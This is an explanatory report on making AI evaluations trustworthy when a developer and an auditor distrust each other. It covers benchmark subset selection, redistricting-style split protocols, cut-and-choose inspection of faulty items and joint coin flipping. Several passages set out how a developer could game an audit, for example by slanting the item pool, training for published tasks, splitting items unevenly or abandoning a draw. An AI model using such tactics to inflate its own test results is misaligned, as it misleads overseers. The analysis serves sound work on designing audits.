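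Their first definition, *positional representation*, protects models from being overlooked. Given a threshold g, any model that ranks among the top r on at least ℓ × g benchmarks in the full collection must also rank among the top r on at least ℓ of the chosen ones, for every r. With 100 benchmarks and g = 10, a model that comes first on 23 of them must come first on at least two of the chosen ones.

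The definition sets no upper limit. A model that reaches the top ten on exactly g benchmarks could do so on every chosen one, so a developer with a say in the selection could favour its own model without breaking the rule. The second definition, *positional proportionality*, limits this by requiring that, for every model and every r, the share of benchmarks on which the model ranks in the top r differ by at most ε between the full collection and the selection. If a model ranks first on 20 of 100 benchmarks and ε is 0.04, it must rank first on 16% to 24% of the chosen benchmarks. Any scoring rule that awards points for positions then gives each model an average within ε of its average on the full collection.

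For m models, (1/ε²) × log(2m) benchmarks are always enough for proportionality, however many the full collection contains. With 120 models and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 548, which is more than the 141 benchmarks in Procaccia and colleagues' study of BIG-bench, a large collection of language-model tasks. Real collections need fewer benchmarks than this worst-case formula gives. For BIG-bench and for HELM, another broad collection, their methods found selections that were smaller than the official "Lite" versions and met stricter standards of representation and proportionality.

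Both definitions rely on rankings of models already tested. Procaccia and colleagues warn that the selection may not suit new models and recommend recomputing it periodically. An audit usually concerns a new model, so quotas by subject or language may be more useful. A generalised form of their definitions covers such quotas. In the version based on ε, if 30% of the pool is in Chinese, the share of Chinese items in the selection must be within ε of 30%.

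### Who writes the pool

A fair draw represents only the pool it comes from. Procaccia and colleagues say their method likewise passes on any bias in the full collection. Whoever writes or filters the items can therefore influence the score before the split.

Suppose the developer wrote the 500 easy items in the example above, of which the model passes 90%, and outsiders wrote the 500 hard ones, of which it passes 37.4%, giving a pool score of 63.7%. If the developer had written 700 items and the outsiders 300, with the same pass rates, the pool score would be 74.2%. The difference is more than twice the standard error of a random draw of 100 items, and no method of drawing from the pool would reveal it.

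Letting each side write half of the pool can make the test meaningless, even though it seems fair. The developer would write items that its model is sure to pass, a hostile auditor would write items that the model is sure to fail, and every model tested this way would score about 50%. The two sides could limit this by trying all the items on a panel of other models and keeping only those that some of the panel pass and others fail. The audited model must not be on the panel, since filtering by its results would bias the test for or against it. Publishing a separate score for each half would also help, because the gap between the scores would show readers how much the result depends on who wrote the items.

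Outside authors with no stake in the result have less reason to write slanted items, but they may still miss whole subjects. An outside author who hopes for more work from one side does have a stake. It is safer if both sides agree on the authors, as well as the auditor, before anyone writes an item.

Quotas prevent a shift like the one from 63.7% to 74.2% if the sides agree on them before they know who will write what. A quota fixes how many items each subject or difficulty level gets, but not how hard the items within a category are, so a developer that has to supply 100 chemistry questions can supply the 100 easiest. The label "hard" needs a definition that doesn't depend on the author's opinion, such as the share of panel models that fail the item.

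A list of exclusions can't cover items that nobody wrote, but readers can use the number of items on it to calculate the largest effect that filtering could have had, as with the 23 problems that OpenAI left out of SWE-bench Verified. If the developer had removed 50 items from an original 1,050 to make the worked pool, it could have raised the score by at most three points. An auditor who had the excluded items could run them and find the exact effect. Some exclusions are legitimate, because faulty items have to be removed.

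### Training for the test

The content of a test also influences what developers train their models to do. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues model this as a game between an evaluator and a developer. A *task* in the game is a whole kind of problem, and society cares about some tasks more than others. The evaluator knows only some of the tasks that matter. It first announces how it will select tasks and compute the score. The developer then chooses its model, and finally the evaluator runs the test.

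If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, the developer does best by training for exactly those tasks. Truong and colleagues prove that no fixed set can guarantee the best model for society unless it covers every task. Their proof supposes that one omitted task matters so much that a model trained for the published set is the wrong choice. This shows that any incomplete set can fail, but not how much usually goes wrong.

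The result changes if the evaluator keeps its tasks private and scores the model on one of them, drawn at random. The developer then has to train for everything it thinks might come up. Let μ be the distribution of importance over all tasks and π the developer's belief about which task it will face. The loss to society, compared with the best possible model, is at most

4B × TV(μ, π),

where B is the largest difference that two models can show on a single task. TV is the *total variation distance*, which is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The loss can never exceed B, so the formula is informative only when the distance is below a quarter.

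Private tasks can thus encourage a developer to prepare for problems that the evaluator has never thought of. This works only while the developer believes that such problems might be on the test. Each round of testing reveals some tasks, and the developer learns what the evaluator leaves out. If its beliefs were right at the start, there are F tasks in total, and the evaluator reveals k of them per round, the loss after t rounds is at most

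4B × kt / (kt + F).

With 400 tasks, revealing one per round limits the loss after ten rounds to about 10% of B, while revealing ten per round raises the limit to 80%. But a score based on one task is very noisy, and the variance of a score based on k tasks falls only in proportion to 1/k, so the evaluator has to give up some secrecy to get a steadier score.

Divide-and-choose makes this problem worse when the developer is the divider, because the developer sees the whole pool at once. The developer must therefore commit to a model before seeing the items, and a later model needs new items.

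Truong and colleagues also consider an evaluator that keeps looking for gaps in its tasks and filling them. It could find these gaps through reports of failures in real use, reviews of the languages and skills its tests cover, or checks on whether models change rank on different subsets of tasks. In their analysis, the loss rises at first, while the developer learns faster than the evaluator, and later falls towards a low level that depends on how the evaluator makes its corrections.

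They tested these predictions in a simulation based on MMLU-Pro. From the results of 48 AI systems on 13,542 questions, they estimated eight underlying skills and how much each question depends on them. They then simulated a developer that divides a limited capacity among the skills, and an evaluator that knows only four of the skills and 90 of the 400 tasks. When the evaluator published its tasks, the developer neglected the other four skills, no matter how many tasks the evaluator used. When the evaluator drew a task at random, a developer that knew about all eight skills and had enough sample tasks came close to the best model for society. Over 200 rounds without corrections, the loss kept growing, and it grew faster when the evaluator revealed more tasks per round, but with corrections it rose and then fell.

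The simulated developer allocated skills by formula and trained no real model, so the experiment is better evidence for the logic of the game than for the size of the effect. The assumption that evaluators can keep filling gaps is also hard to meet. HELM added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, according to Truong and colleagues, while researchers produced hundreds every year.

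## What has been learned from split-and-pick rules for drawing electoral districts?

American states must divide their voters into districts of equal population, each of which elects one member of Congress. The two main parties want opposite things from the map, much as a developer and a hostile auditor do from a test. Researchers have proposed several rules for drawing the map jointly, and their results are the best available evidence on how two opponents behave when they take turns dividing up indivisible units.

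A party that draws the map alone can *crack* the other side's supporters, spreading them over districts that they narrowly lose, and *pack* the rest into a few districts that they win with many more votes than they need. If geography sets no limits, a party with 40% of the vote can win 80% of the seats by drawing the map, but wins none if its opponent draws it. Real maps are less extreme, but in Pennsylvania in 2012, Republicans won 13 of the 18 seats even though Democrats received 51% of the vote.

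### Choosing sides of a split

Zeph Landau, Oneil Reid and Ilona Yershov published one of the first such protocols in 2009. Landau and Su (2014) explain how it works in *Fair Division and Redistricting*. An administrator draws a series of lines through the state. The first line has one district's worth of people on its left, the second has two, and so on, with each left side containing the previous one. For each line, each party says on which side it would rather draw the districts, knowing that the other party will draw the rest.

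If the parties want different sides of some line, each gets the side it wants, and if one party has no preference, the other chooses. Otherwise, they want the same side of every line. Both prefer the right side while it contains most of the state and the left side once that has become larger, so their preference switches at some point. The administrator takes the lines just before and just after the switch, and randomly picks one of them and which party gets which side.

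The guarantee follows from addition. Suppose a party wins *a* seats on the left and *a′* on the right when it draws those sides itself, and *b* and *b′* when its opponent does. With that dividing line, its best result is *a* + *a′* and its worst is *b* + *b′*. If each party draws one side, it wins either *a* + *b′* or *b* + *a′* seats. These two results have the same average as the best and worst, so at least one of them is no less than the midpoint between the best and worst.

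Landau and Su tried the protocol on a model state with 25 parcels of land and five districts, in which one party had 50.12% of the vote. Either party could win four seats by drawing the map alone. Under the protocol, each won two or three. They also suggest running the protocol with several sequences of lines, having both parties rank the resulting maps, and using the map whose lower ranking of the two is highest.

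In *An analysis of a fair division protocol for drawing legislative districts*, De Silva, Gales and colleagues (2018) tested how far the result can be from the midpoint between a party's best and worst possible maps. Without geographic limits, the difference is never more than two seats, but it can reach two. In their example of a ten-district state, a party with about 42% of the vote has a midpoint of four seats, and the random pick gives it two, three, four or five.

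There is no such limit if districts have to be compact. In one of their examples, a state could have 400 districts, with a party's supporters living in ten clusters, each just large enough to carry a district. The party would win ten seats if it drew the map and none if its opponent did, so its midpoint is five. But if the administrator's first nine lines each cut through a cluster, the party wins one seat or none.

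De Silva and colleagues acknowledge that this requires very carefully placed lines, and repeating the protocol with different lines would make it unlikely. The protocol still relies on an administrator both parties trust. In an AI test, such a person could simply draw the items at random.

### Drawing and freezing in turn

*A partisan districting protocol with provably nonpartisan outcomes* (Pegden, Procaccia and Yu, 2017) proposes a protocol called I-cut-you-freeze, which needs no administrator. The first party draws a complete map. The second party freezes one district, making it final, then redraws the rest of the state and hands the map back. They continue until every district is final. Each party draws about half of the final districts, but its opponent chooses which of its proposed districts become final.

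When the weaker party draws, it does best by spreading its voters over as many districts as it can narrowly win and putting none in the others. The stronger party then freezes a district that contains only its own voters, which gains it a seat but uses more votes than necessary. When the stronger party draws, it makes all the districts alike, so it wins whichever one its opponent freezes.

If there are many districts and no geographic limits, a party with a share α of the vote wins this share of the seats:

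- 2α², if α is at most one half
- 1 − 2(1 − α)², if α is more than one half.

A party with 40% of the vote therefore wins 32% of the seats. This is less than its proportional share, but it no longer matters much who draws first. Apart from rounding effects, the party with more votes also wins more seats.

The protocol also limits how far a party can concentrate a group of voters. With ten districts and no geographic limits, if the group is no larger than one district, either party can prevent any district from containing more than about 41% of it, even if the opponent draws first. Pegden and colleagues compare this with a simpler rule under which each party freezes a district it drew itself. That rule gives proportional results, but it would let a party put the whole group into one district on its first turn.

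Exactly computing the best moves on a real map is too hard, so researchers have used approximations. *A Bisection Protocol for Political Redistricting* compares I-cut-you-freeze with a protocol in which the parties take turns halving every piece of the state. In Iowa, both produced districts that were fairer on three common measures than the ones then in use.

In *Agentmandering*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents play a version of I-cut-you-freeze using 2020 census and voting data. In most of the seven swing states reported, the protocol's maps had the lowest or nearly the lowest partisan bias of the methods compared. Its results also varied at least a hundred times less than those of methods that sample maps at random. However, the agents could only choose among maps that a neutral program had generated, so the experiment provides little evidence about a party that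 can draw any map it likes.

### Drawing half-districts and pairing them

*A Partisan Solution to Partisan Gerrymandering* (Palmer, Schneer and DeLuca, 2023) describes the define-combine procedure, in which each party takes one turn. One party, the definer, draws twice as many districts as the state needs, each with half the usual population. The other party, the combiner, then joins neighbouring half-districts in pairs to make the final map.

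In a simplified Iowa with five districts and an even vote, either party could win four seats by drawing the map alone. Under define-combine, the definer wins three seats and the combiner wins two, regardless of which party is the definer.

Palmer and colleagues then simulated all 429 seats in states with at least two districts, using the 2020 presidential vote. Democrats won 334 seats when they drew every map alone and 137 when Republicans did, a difference of 197. Under define-combine, switching the parties' roles shifted only 46 seats. The definer's advantage accounted for 42 of these, and the other four came from Florida, Texas and California, where each party did slightly better as the combiner.

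The proofs are less encouraging than the simulations. In *Supplementary Material for A Partisan Solution to Partisan Gerrymandering*, Palmer, Schneer and DeLuca work out the best moves without geographic limits. A definer with less than a third of the vote fills as many half-districts as it can with its own voters and wins a proportional share of seats. Between a third and a half, it does better by making as many half-districts as possible in which it has half the voters. The combiner can win districts containing these only by pairing them with half-districts where it is stronger, and when those run out, the definer wins the remaining pairs. The definer's share of the seats is 4V − 1, where V is its share of the vote. With half the vote or more, the definer wins every seat.

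The table shows the share of seats that a minority party wins under each rule if there are many districts and no geographic limits.

| Share of the vote | Draws the map alone | I-cut-you-freeze, either role | Define-combine, as definer | Define-combine, as combiner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 8% | 20% | 0% |
| 30% | 60% | 18% | 30% | 0% |
| 40% | 80% | 32% | 60% | 0% |
| 49% | 98% | 48% | 96% | 0% |

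In theory, define-combine gives the combiner almost no protection in a closely divided state. But when Palmer and colleagues adjusted the vote in 13 competitive states to an even split, switching which party defined and which combined shifted only 12 of 174 seats. Switching which party drew the map alone shifted 108.

Much of the difference comes from geography. On a real map, the definer can't gather voters from opposite ends of the state into one half-district. The computer search may also have missed some of the definer's best maps. However, the procedure still reduced the definer's advantage on small grids where Palmer and colleagues could check every possibility. Test items have no geography, so the theoretical results are the better guide to how define-combine would work for them.

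### What the first move is worth

Mixon and Villar (2018), in *Utility Ghost*, point out that I-cut-you-freeze gives the second party no protection in a state with two districts. Freezing one district also fixes the other, so the first party draws the whole map. New Hampshire has two districts, and if they must be connected, similar in population and made of whole counties, there are seven possible maps. On the 2016 presidential vote, six of these maps give each party one seat, and the seventh, which Democrats would get by drawing first, gives Democrats both.

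The advantage of drawing first shrinks as the number of districts grows. According to Pegden and colleagues' exact formula, it is worth at most one seat in a ten-district state. A party with 40% of the vote, for example, wins four seats there if it draws first and three if it draws second. That one seat is a tenth of the total, compared with half in a two-district state.

Smaller moves can reduce the advantage further. In Mixon and Villar's own protocol, the parties take turns assigning one small area, or even one voter, to a district. After each move, the player must be able to show that a legal map is still possible. In New Hampshire, each party wins one seat under best play, no matter who starts. Mixon and Villar also prove that two parties with equal votes win the same number of seats if the districts are large and there are no geographic limits.

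*The Fairness of Redistricting Ghost* (Liang and Amenta, 2024) extends this to unequal votes and proves that the minority party can always come within one seat of its proportional share, rounded to the nearest whole seat.

Another way to restrain the party that draws first is to let its opponent choose the threshold for winning a district. In *A Cut-And-Choose Mechanism to Prevent Gerrymandering* (Tucker-Foltz, 2018), one party draws the map, and the other then picks a vote share of at least half that a party must exceed to win a district. A coin toss decides any district where neither party exceeds it. If both parties play optimally, each party's expected number of seats is proportional to its vote, with a rounding error of less than half a seat.

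Tucker-Foltz applies the rule to Wisconsin in 2012, where Democrats had 50.42% of the vote but won only three of eight seats. Democrats could have set the threshold at 63%, keeping their three seats and sending four of the five Republican seats to a coin toss, for an expected total of five.

### Copying the rules in an AI test

Moving voters between districts can change how many seats a party wins, because a narrow majority is enough to win a district. But a test score is an average, so an uneven split followed by a random pick helps the divider only if there is a pass mark. If both sides can predict the scores, swapping the roles of divider and chooser changes the score by at most one item, so there is little first-mover advantage to remove.

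Suppose the developer and auditor applied I-cut-you-freeze to the worked pool of 1,000 items. In each of ten rounds, one side divides the remaining items into parts of ten and the other picks a part for the evaluation set, then they swap roles. If both can predict every result, the auditor picks parts with six passes and the developer picks parts with seven. The score is 65% whoever starts, compared with 63% or 64% when one side divides and the other picks once. Taking turns makes the roles equal but puts the score slightly further from the true 63.7%.

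The protocols work much worse when one side has better data. The proofs for I-cut-you-freeze, define-combine and the turn-taking protocols all assume that both parties know how everyone will vote. Landau and Su let each party use its own forecast, but each party's guarantee then holds only according to its own forecast, so a party with poor data may get less than it expects.

If only the developer could predict the results, the ten-round version would give it five chances to pick the best of more than 90 random parts. It would usually find one with nine or ten passes, which would raise the expected score to about 80%. If only a hostile auditor could predict them, the score would fall to about 45%. Both errors are larger than the error when the informed side picks one part of 100.

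Having the developer and auditor take turns adding single items would be even worse. When parties take turns assigning voters, every voter ends up in some district, but in a test only the selected items count. An informed developer would add 50 items that the model passes and an informed hostile auditor would add 50 that it fails, so almost every model would score 50%.

Define-combine is safer to copy because the second side only pairs the pieces. The developer could divide the pool into 20 parts of 50 items, the auditor could join them into ten pairs, and a random draw could select one pair. Neither side could change the expected score, whatever it knew. An honest auditor with some idea of which parts the model would score high on could make the result more reliable by pairing them with parts where it would score low.

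An auditor with no such information would have to pair the parts at random. The developer could then put 45 items that its model passes in each of 14 parts and have a 48% chance of reaching a 90% pass mark, compared with 70% when the auditor picks one of ten whole parts. Drawing one item at random from each of 100 small groups reduces the developer's chance to almost nothing. Pairing is therefore mainly worth considering when items have to stay together, such as when many questions refer to the same long document.

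## How does cut-and-choose catch faulty test items?

Drawing items fairly doesn't fix faulty ones, and faulty items are common. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-centred AI model, describes an audit of Arabic benchmarks that removed 3,634 of 69,168 items, or 5.3%. The share removed ranged from 0.6% in one benchmark to 18.2% in another, and wrong answer keys were the most common fault. Cut-and-choose lets an auditor check a random sample for such faults while the rest of the pool stays sealed. Cryptographers worked out much of its mathematics to check encrypted computations.

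### Encrypted circuits

*Secure two-party computation* lets two parties calculate something from their private data without showing each other the data. For example, two companies could find out which of them pays its engineers more without revealing any salaries. In a method Andrew Yao introduced in 1986, one company (the builder) writes the calculation as a circuit of simple logic gates and encrypts it. The other (the evaluator) runs the encrypted circuit and learns only the result.

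The encryption also hides what the circuit computes from the evaluator, so a dishonest builder could send one that always gives the builder as the better payer. With cut-and-choose, the builder sends many circuits that should all compute the same thing. The evaluator picks some at random to be opened and checks them. If they are correct, it runs the others and accepts the majority answer.

The evaluator can't safely stop when the answers conflict, even though a conflict proves that the builder cheated. *Fast Cut-and-Choose-Based Protocols for Malicious and Covert Adversaries* (Lindell, 2015) gives the example of a builder who includes one bad circuit that outputs nonsense whenever the evaluator's secret input begins with a 0. If the evaluator then stopped, the builder would learn the first digit of the input.

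To cheat under the majority rule, the builder needs at least half of the circuits that the evaluator runs to be bad. Suppose there are 128 circuits and the evaluator opens 64. The builder does best by making 32 bad circuits, half of the 64 that remain. The probability that all 32 escape the check is about 2⁻⁴⁰, or one in a trillion. In general, if the evaluator opens half of s circuits, the builder's chance of cheating is at most 2^(−0.311s). Opening 60% lowers this bound to 2^(−0.32s), so 125 circuits give the same security as 128 with half opened.

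Lindell's scheme needs only 40 circuits because it lets the evaluator act on conflicting answers. After running the circuits, the two companies carry out a second, much smaller secure computation. If the evaluator enters two conflicting answers, it receives the builder's secret input and can work out the correct result by itself. The builder can't tell whether this has happened. One correct circuit among those run is therefore enough to protect the evaluator, so the builder succeeds only if every circuit run is bad and every circuit opened is good. The evaluator opens each circuit independently with probability 1/2, so with s circuits the builder's chance of guessing every choice correctly is 2⁻ˢ.

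At about the same time, *Efficient Secure Two-Party Computation Using Symmetric Cut-and-Choose* (Huang, Katz and Evans, 2013) proposed that both companies build circuits and check each other's. A company can then cheat successfully only if its bad circuits are exactly the half that the other company leaves unopened. Each company must build about a third as many circuits as under the majority rule.

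These tiny probabilities don't carry over to test items. A few bad circuits can't change the result if the protocol takes the majority output or uses the good circuits to detect the bad ones, so the builder has to get many bad circuits past the check. A test score, however, is an average, so each faulty item the auditor misses can shift it a little. If the auditor opens 100 items from a pool of 1,000, they have a 90% chance of missing a single planted faulty item.

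### Opening test items

The owner of the pool first publishes a commitment to every item. A random draw that neither side controls then picks the items the owner must open, and the auditor inspects them. If they are sound, the auditor scores the model on items that stayed sealed. If the auditor wrote the items, the developer or an independent expert should inspect them instead. Karamuk and colleagues advise treating any selected item the owner fails to open as faulty, since the owner could otherwise withhold the bad ones.

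Inspectors can find many kinds of faults in test items. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the 2,500 items of Humanity's Last Exam and found questions that were ambiguous, rested on false premises or left out necessary information, as well as answers that were wrong or incomplete. The reviewers accepted only 668 items as released, repaired 1,143 and could not settle the other 689. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the revised benchmark. A question can also be trivial, which raises every model's score.

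Some faults can't be seen in the question or its answer key. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) examined the first 100 questions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and found about 30 of them invalid, roughly 28 because of faulty automatic grading. The owner's commitment should therefore include the grading program, and inspectors should test it on real model answers.

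### The chance of finding a fault

Suppose b of the N items in a pool are faulty and the auditor opens m at random. Write C(N, m) for the number of ways to choose m items from N. Of these possible choices, C(N − b, m) contain no faulty item, so

chance of opening at least one faulty item = 1 − C(N − b, m) / C(N, m).

When b is small compared with N, this is close to 1 − (1 − m/N)ᵇ, because each faulty item is missed with probability 1 − m/N. The table gives the chance for a pool of 1,000 items.

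| Faulty items in the pool | 50 opened | 100 opened | 200 opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| 10 | 40% | 65% | 89% |
| 50 | 93% | 99.6% | More than 99.9% |

If only a handful of items are faulty, the auditor will usually miss them, but they can't change the average score much. If the auditor opens 100 items from a pool of 1,000, ten faulty ones among the other 900 can shift the average over those 900 by at most 1.1 points. Fifty could shift it by 5.6 points, but the auditor would miss all 50 only about once in 220 audits. If the auditor finds nothing wrong in the 100 items, it can be 95% confident that the pool contains fewer than 29 faulty ones, which could shift the average by at most 3.1 points. However, in a safety test that fails a model for one catastrophic answer, a single faulty item could decide the result.

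The formula also assumes that inspectors recognise every fault they see. Three experts reviewed each problem in SWE-bench Verified before OpenAI released it, but when OpenAI later rechecked 138 of the harder ones, it found serious faults in 82 (59.4%). At least 16% of the whole benchmark was therefore seriously faulty. If inspectors recognise only half of all faults, opening 100 items from the pool of 1,000 reveals a problem about 40% of the time when ten items are faulty, and about 92% of the time when 50 are.

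### How many items to open

The evaluator of an encrypted circuit usually needs far fewer resources to check the circuit than to run it. It must receive the whole circuit over the network to run it, but can check it using only a fingerprint and a short seed from which to rebuild it. *The Cut-and-Choose Game and Its Application to Cryptographic Protocols* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2016) analyses how this difference affects the best number of checks.

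They treat the choice as a game with a fixed, public number of circuits, n. The builder chooses how many to make bad. The evaluator chooses how many to run, e, and checks the other n − e. If running a circuit costs r times as much as checking one, the evaluator pays

r × e + (n − e).

It minimizes expected resource use while keeping the builder's chance of cheating successfully below a limit such as 2⁻⁴⁰, however many bad circuits the builder makes.

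The evaluator does best to choose e, the number of circuits it runs, at random and keep it hidden until the builder has committed to every circuit. In a protocol like Lindell's, the builder can win only if exactly e circuits are bad, so hiding e forces the builder to guess that number as well as which circuits will be run. With r = 10, the best strategy in Zhu and colleagues' analysis uses 65 circuits, and the evaluator runs 11 of them about 80% of the time, 10 about 16% of the time and fewer otherwise. This strategy reduces network traffic by 26%. With r = 100, the best strategy uses 180 circuits, the evaluator nearly always runs seven, and traffic falls by 57%.

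The method reduced network traffic by a factor of 1.2 to 10, depending on the setting. It made majority-rule protocols 12% faster on a fast local network and 106% faster over a slow connection, or 258% with 16-core machines. Protocols like Lindell's gained no speed on the fast network, where running and checking took almost the same time. Most of the savings came from adapting the number of checks to the resources they use. For majority-rule protocols with r up to 100, randomising the number added only about 1% to 11%. Zhu and Huang (2017) later found a fast way to compute the best strategy when the number of checks is random and hidden, in *Cost-Aware Cut-and-Choose Games with Applications in Cryptography and Prefix-Free Codes*.

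With test items, inspection is usually the expensive part. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a set of 731 programming tasks, in which five engineers reviewed each task that an automatic filter had flagged. If each engineer spent an hour on a task at $100 an hour, inspecting it would cost $500. Running a coding agent on a task costs about $1 at the prices Ge and colleagues reported for SWE-bench Verified.

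Zhu and colleagues give results only for cases where running a circuit takes at least as many resources as checking it. But for protocols like Lindell's, their equations apply equally well to the opposite case. If checking a circuit took ten times the resources of running it, the evaluator would usually check 11 of the 65 circuits and run the other 54. If an auditor checked test items in the same proportion, each faulty item would have an 83% chance of escaping the check, and any that escaped could affect the score.

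Randomising the number of checks doesn't help with test items either. If ten of 1,000 items are faulty and the auditor always opens 100, it misses all ten 35% of the time. If it tosses a coin to decide between opening 50 and opening 150, it still opens 100 on average but misses all ten 40% of the time, because opening 50 fewer items lowers the chance of detection more than opening 50 more raises it. The auditor can therefore announce the number in advance, as long as nobody can predict which items it will open.

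A quick first screen can reduce the work of inspection. OpenAI's filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks, so the engineers did 1,430 reviews instead of 3,655. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, 98% of the GSM8K questions that OpenAI's o1 model flagged were invalid. That figure, the model's precision, doesn't measure how many invalid questions it missed, so inspectors should also look at some of the items that a screen passes.

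A screen should cover items the model passes as well as those it fails. If inspectors look only at failures, they will find faults that lowered the score but miss those that raised it, such as tests that accept incomplete work. In OpenAI's audit, such tests were the problem engineers named most often for 9.4% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks.

Large penalties can deter cheating even when the auditor inspects few items. Suppose an owner gains G if one planted faulty item goes undetected and loses R if the auditor catches it. Karamuk and colleagues calculate that cheating brings no expected gain if the chance of opening the item is at least G/(G + R). If the auditor opens one item in ten, the penalty must be at least nine times the gain, and if it opens one in twenty, at least 19 times. Penalties this large are hard to justify when the auditor can't tell an honest mistake from a planted one.

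### Private benchmarks

*TRUCE* uses cut-and-choose to audit private benchmarks, whose owners want to show that the benchmarks are good without publishing them. The auditor opens κ items at random and approves the benchmark if every one is good. If fewer than α% of the items are good, the benchmark passes with a probability of at most about (α/100)^κ. With 100 opened items and α = 95, this bound is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

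This rule is too strict for most real benchmarks. A single bad encrypted circuit proves cheating because an honest builder makes none, but honest authors of test items do make mistakes. A benchmark with 1% faulty items would fail 63% of the time, and one with the 5.3% fault rate found in the Arabic benchmarks would almost always fail.

The two sides could instead agree on how many faults to tolerate. Suppose they reject a pool of 1,000 items if the auditor finds five or more faulty ones in a sample of 100. A pool with 2% faulty items would then fail only about 4% of the time, and one with 10% would pass only about 2% of the time. Pools in between are harder to judge, and one with 5% faulty items would pass about 43% of the time.

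*TRUCE* also notes that an owner could show the auditor a good dataset and then test models on a poor one. The owner therefore has to prove that the test used the committed items. One solution is to run the test on trusted hardware, which keeps a program and its data sealed even from the machine's operator. This added about 1% to the time that the language model Llama 2 7B needed per item, whereas *TRUCE*'s purely cryptographic method took more than 230 times as long as an ordinary run. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar system that publishes signed results in a public registry. Such hardware can prove which items a test used, but someone still has to inspect the items for faults.

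Wohnig and colleagues propose PeerBench, a shared testing platform where contributors commit to their tests and grading programs in advance. At least three reviewers rate each test from −1 to 2, and lower-rated tests count for less in a model's score. This lets the platform use a contributor's good tests without accepting or rejecting the whole collection. The proposal also includes revealing a random subset of tests so that others can check them against the commitments.

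In *TRUCE*, the auditor picks the items, so outsiders can't verify that the pick was random. Karamuk and colleagues' system avoids this problem, but its current version was not yet in production use in November 2026. Its first planned use is a video benchmark for which several institutions each hold private test cases.

### Faults that a sample of items doesn't reveal

Random opening is poor at finding duplicates, because the auditor has to open both copies to notice them. When it opens 100 of 1,000 items, it has only about a 1% chance of opening both copies of a given pair. If the pool contains 50 such pairs, it has about a 39% chance of finding even one, compared with 99.6% for 50 items that are each faulty on their own. Comparing fingerprints doesn't help, because the owner mixes a secret random number into each one to stop outsiders from testing guesses about an item's contents, so identical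 items have different fingerprints. Copies of published questions are easier to catch, since the auditor can search for each opened item.

Inspection also uses up items. Opened items are no longer safe for scoring, because the auditor has seen them and they may become public. If each audit opens a tenth of the items that are still sealed, only 59% remain sealed after five audits, before subtracting those that a developer has seen during scoring.

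The most important limit of cut-and-choose is that a sound item can still favour one side. A developer that wrote the pool could fill it with sound questions its model can answer, and the auditor would find no faults however many items it opened. Inspection also would not reveal an uneven split of sound items.

Cut-and-choose and divide-and-choose therefore complement each other. In the pool of 1,000 items, the auditor could first open and inspect 100 chosen at random. The developer would then divide the remaining 900 into 100 groups of nine, and a random draw would pick one item from each group.

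Keeping inspection separate from scoring also stops either side from using disputes about faults to select items. If the developer could challenge any item in the worked pool, it might object only to items its model fails, which would raise the score even if every objection was reasonable. When the two sides can challenge only opened items, they can argue about whether to accept the pool, but neither can remove individual items from the test.

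## How can the pick be made random when neither side trusts the other?

A random pick protects the average score against an uneven split only if neither side can influence the pick. If the auditor draws the random number alone, the developer can't tell whether the draw was honest, and the auditor has the same problem if the developer draws it. Two parties who don't trust each other can still produce a random number together by exchanging a few messages. They can also take the number from a public source that neither controls, which lets outsiders check the draw too.

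### Tossing a coin by telephone

In *Coin Flipping by Telephone*, Blum (1981) imagines a divorced couple, Alice and Bob, who live in different cities and want to toss a coin for the car. Bob won't accept a toss that only Alice can see. In Blum's solution, Alice commits to a number without revealing it, and Bob guesses one of its properties.

Bob starts by publishing a 160-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. Alice picks a number x at random, squares it, divides the result by Bob's number and sends him the remainder. Several numbers leave this same remainder, half of one type and half of another, and Bob can't tell which type Alice picked. He guesses the type, and she then reveals x, which settles the toss. She can't switch to a number of the other type after hearing his guess, because she would have to factor Bob's number to find one. Blum assumed that a thousand Cray-1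 supercomputers working together could not do that in five years.

A commitment does the same job with less arithmetic. Suppose the developer has split the pool into ten parts, numbered 0 to 9, and published a commitment to the split. It secretly picks a digit, say 7, and publishes a commitment to that too. The auditor replies with a digit of its own, say 5. The developer then reveals its 7, and the auditor checks it against the commitment. They add the two digits and keep the last digit of the sum. Since 7 + 5 = 12, they score the model on part 2.

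This draw is fair as long as at least one side picks its digit at random. If the auditor does, every part has the same chance whatever the developer committed to, because each of the auditor's ten possible digits leads to a different part. The same is true if only the developer picks at random. The commitment stops the developer from changing its digit after hearing the auditor's, and it hides the developer's digit while the auditor is choosing. As with test items, the developer has to mix a secret random number into the fingerprint, or the auditor could find the digit by computing the fingerprints of all ten.

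The same method works for small groups. To draw one item from each of 100 groups of ten, each side contributes 100 digits, and they add the two digits for each group.

### Walking away from the result

When the auditor announces its 5, the developer can work out the result before anyone else. Suppose the developer has made an uneven split in which seven of the ten parts are good for it, and the result is part 2, which isn't one of them. It can refuse to reveal its digit and blame a computer failure. If the auditor agrees to start again, the developer's chance of getting a good part rises from 70% to 91%. A second excuse would raise it to 97%.

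Having the auditor commit first helps if only the developer can predict the scores. The auditor then learns the result of the draw first but can't tell whether the part drawn favours the developer, so it gains nothing by stopping the protocol. But a hostile auditor who could also predict the scores could stop whenever the draw favoured the developer.

Cleve (1986) proved in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* that no exchange of messages can fully remove this advantage if an honest party must still get a result when the other stops. At every stage of a toss, each party has a default result that it would use if the other stopped there. Before the first message, the two defaults are independent and match only half the time, but as messages go back and forth, they gradually come to match every time. A cheat can exploit this by following the rules up to some round, checking its own default,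 and then stopping either at once or one message later, depending on whether that default is the result it wants.

For a toss of r rounds, in each of which both parties send a message, Cleve considers 4r + 1 such strategies. Between the start and the end, the probability of a match rises by one half, and Cleve shows that the average bias of the strategies is at least this increase divided by their number. At least one strategy must therefore shift the probability of heads by

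(1/2) / (4r + 1) = 1 / (8r + 2).

This is 1.2 percentage points for ten rounds and about 0.12 for a hundred. A draw among ten parts has the same problem, because the two sides could turn an unbiased digit into an unbiased coin flip by checking whether it is even.

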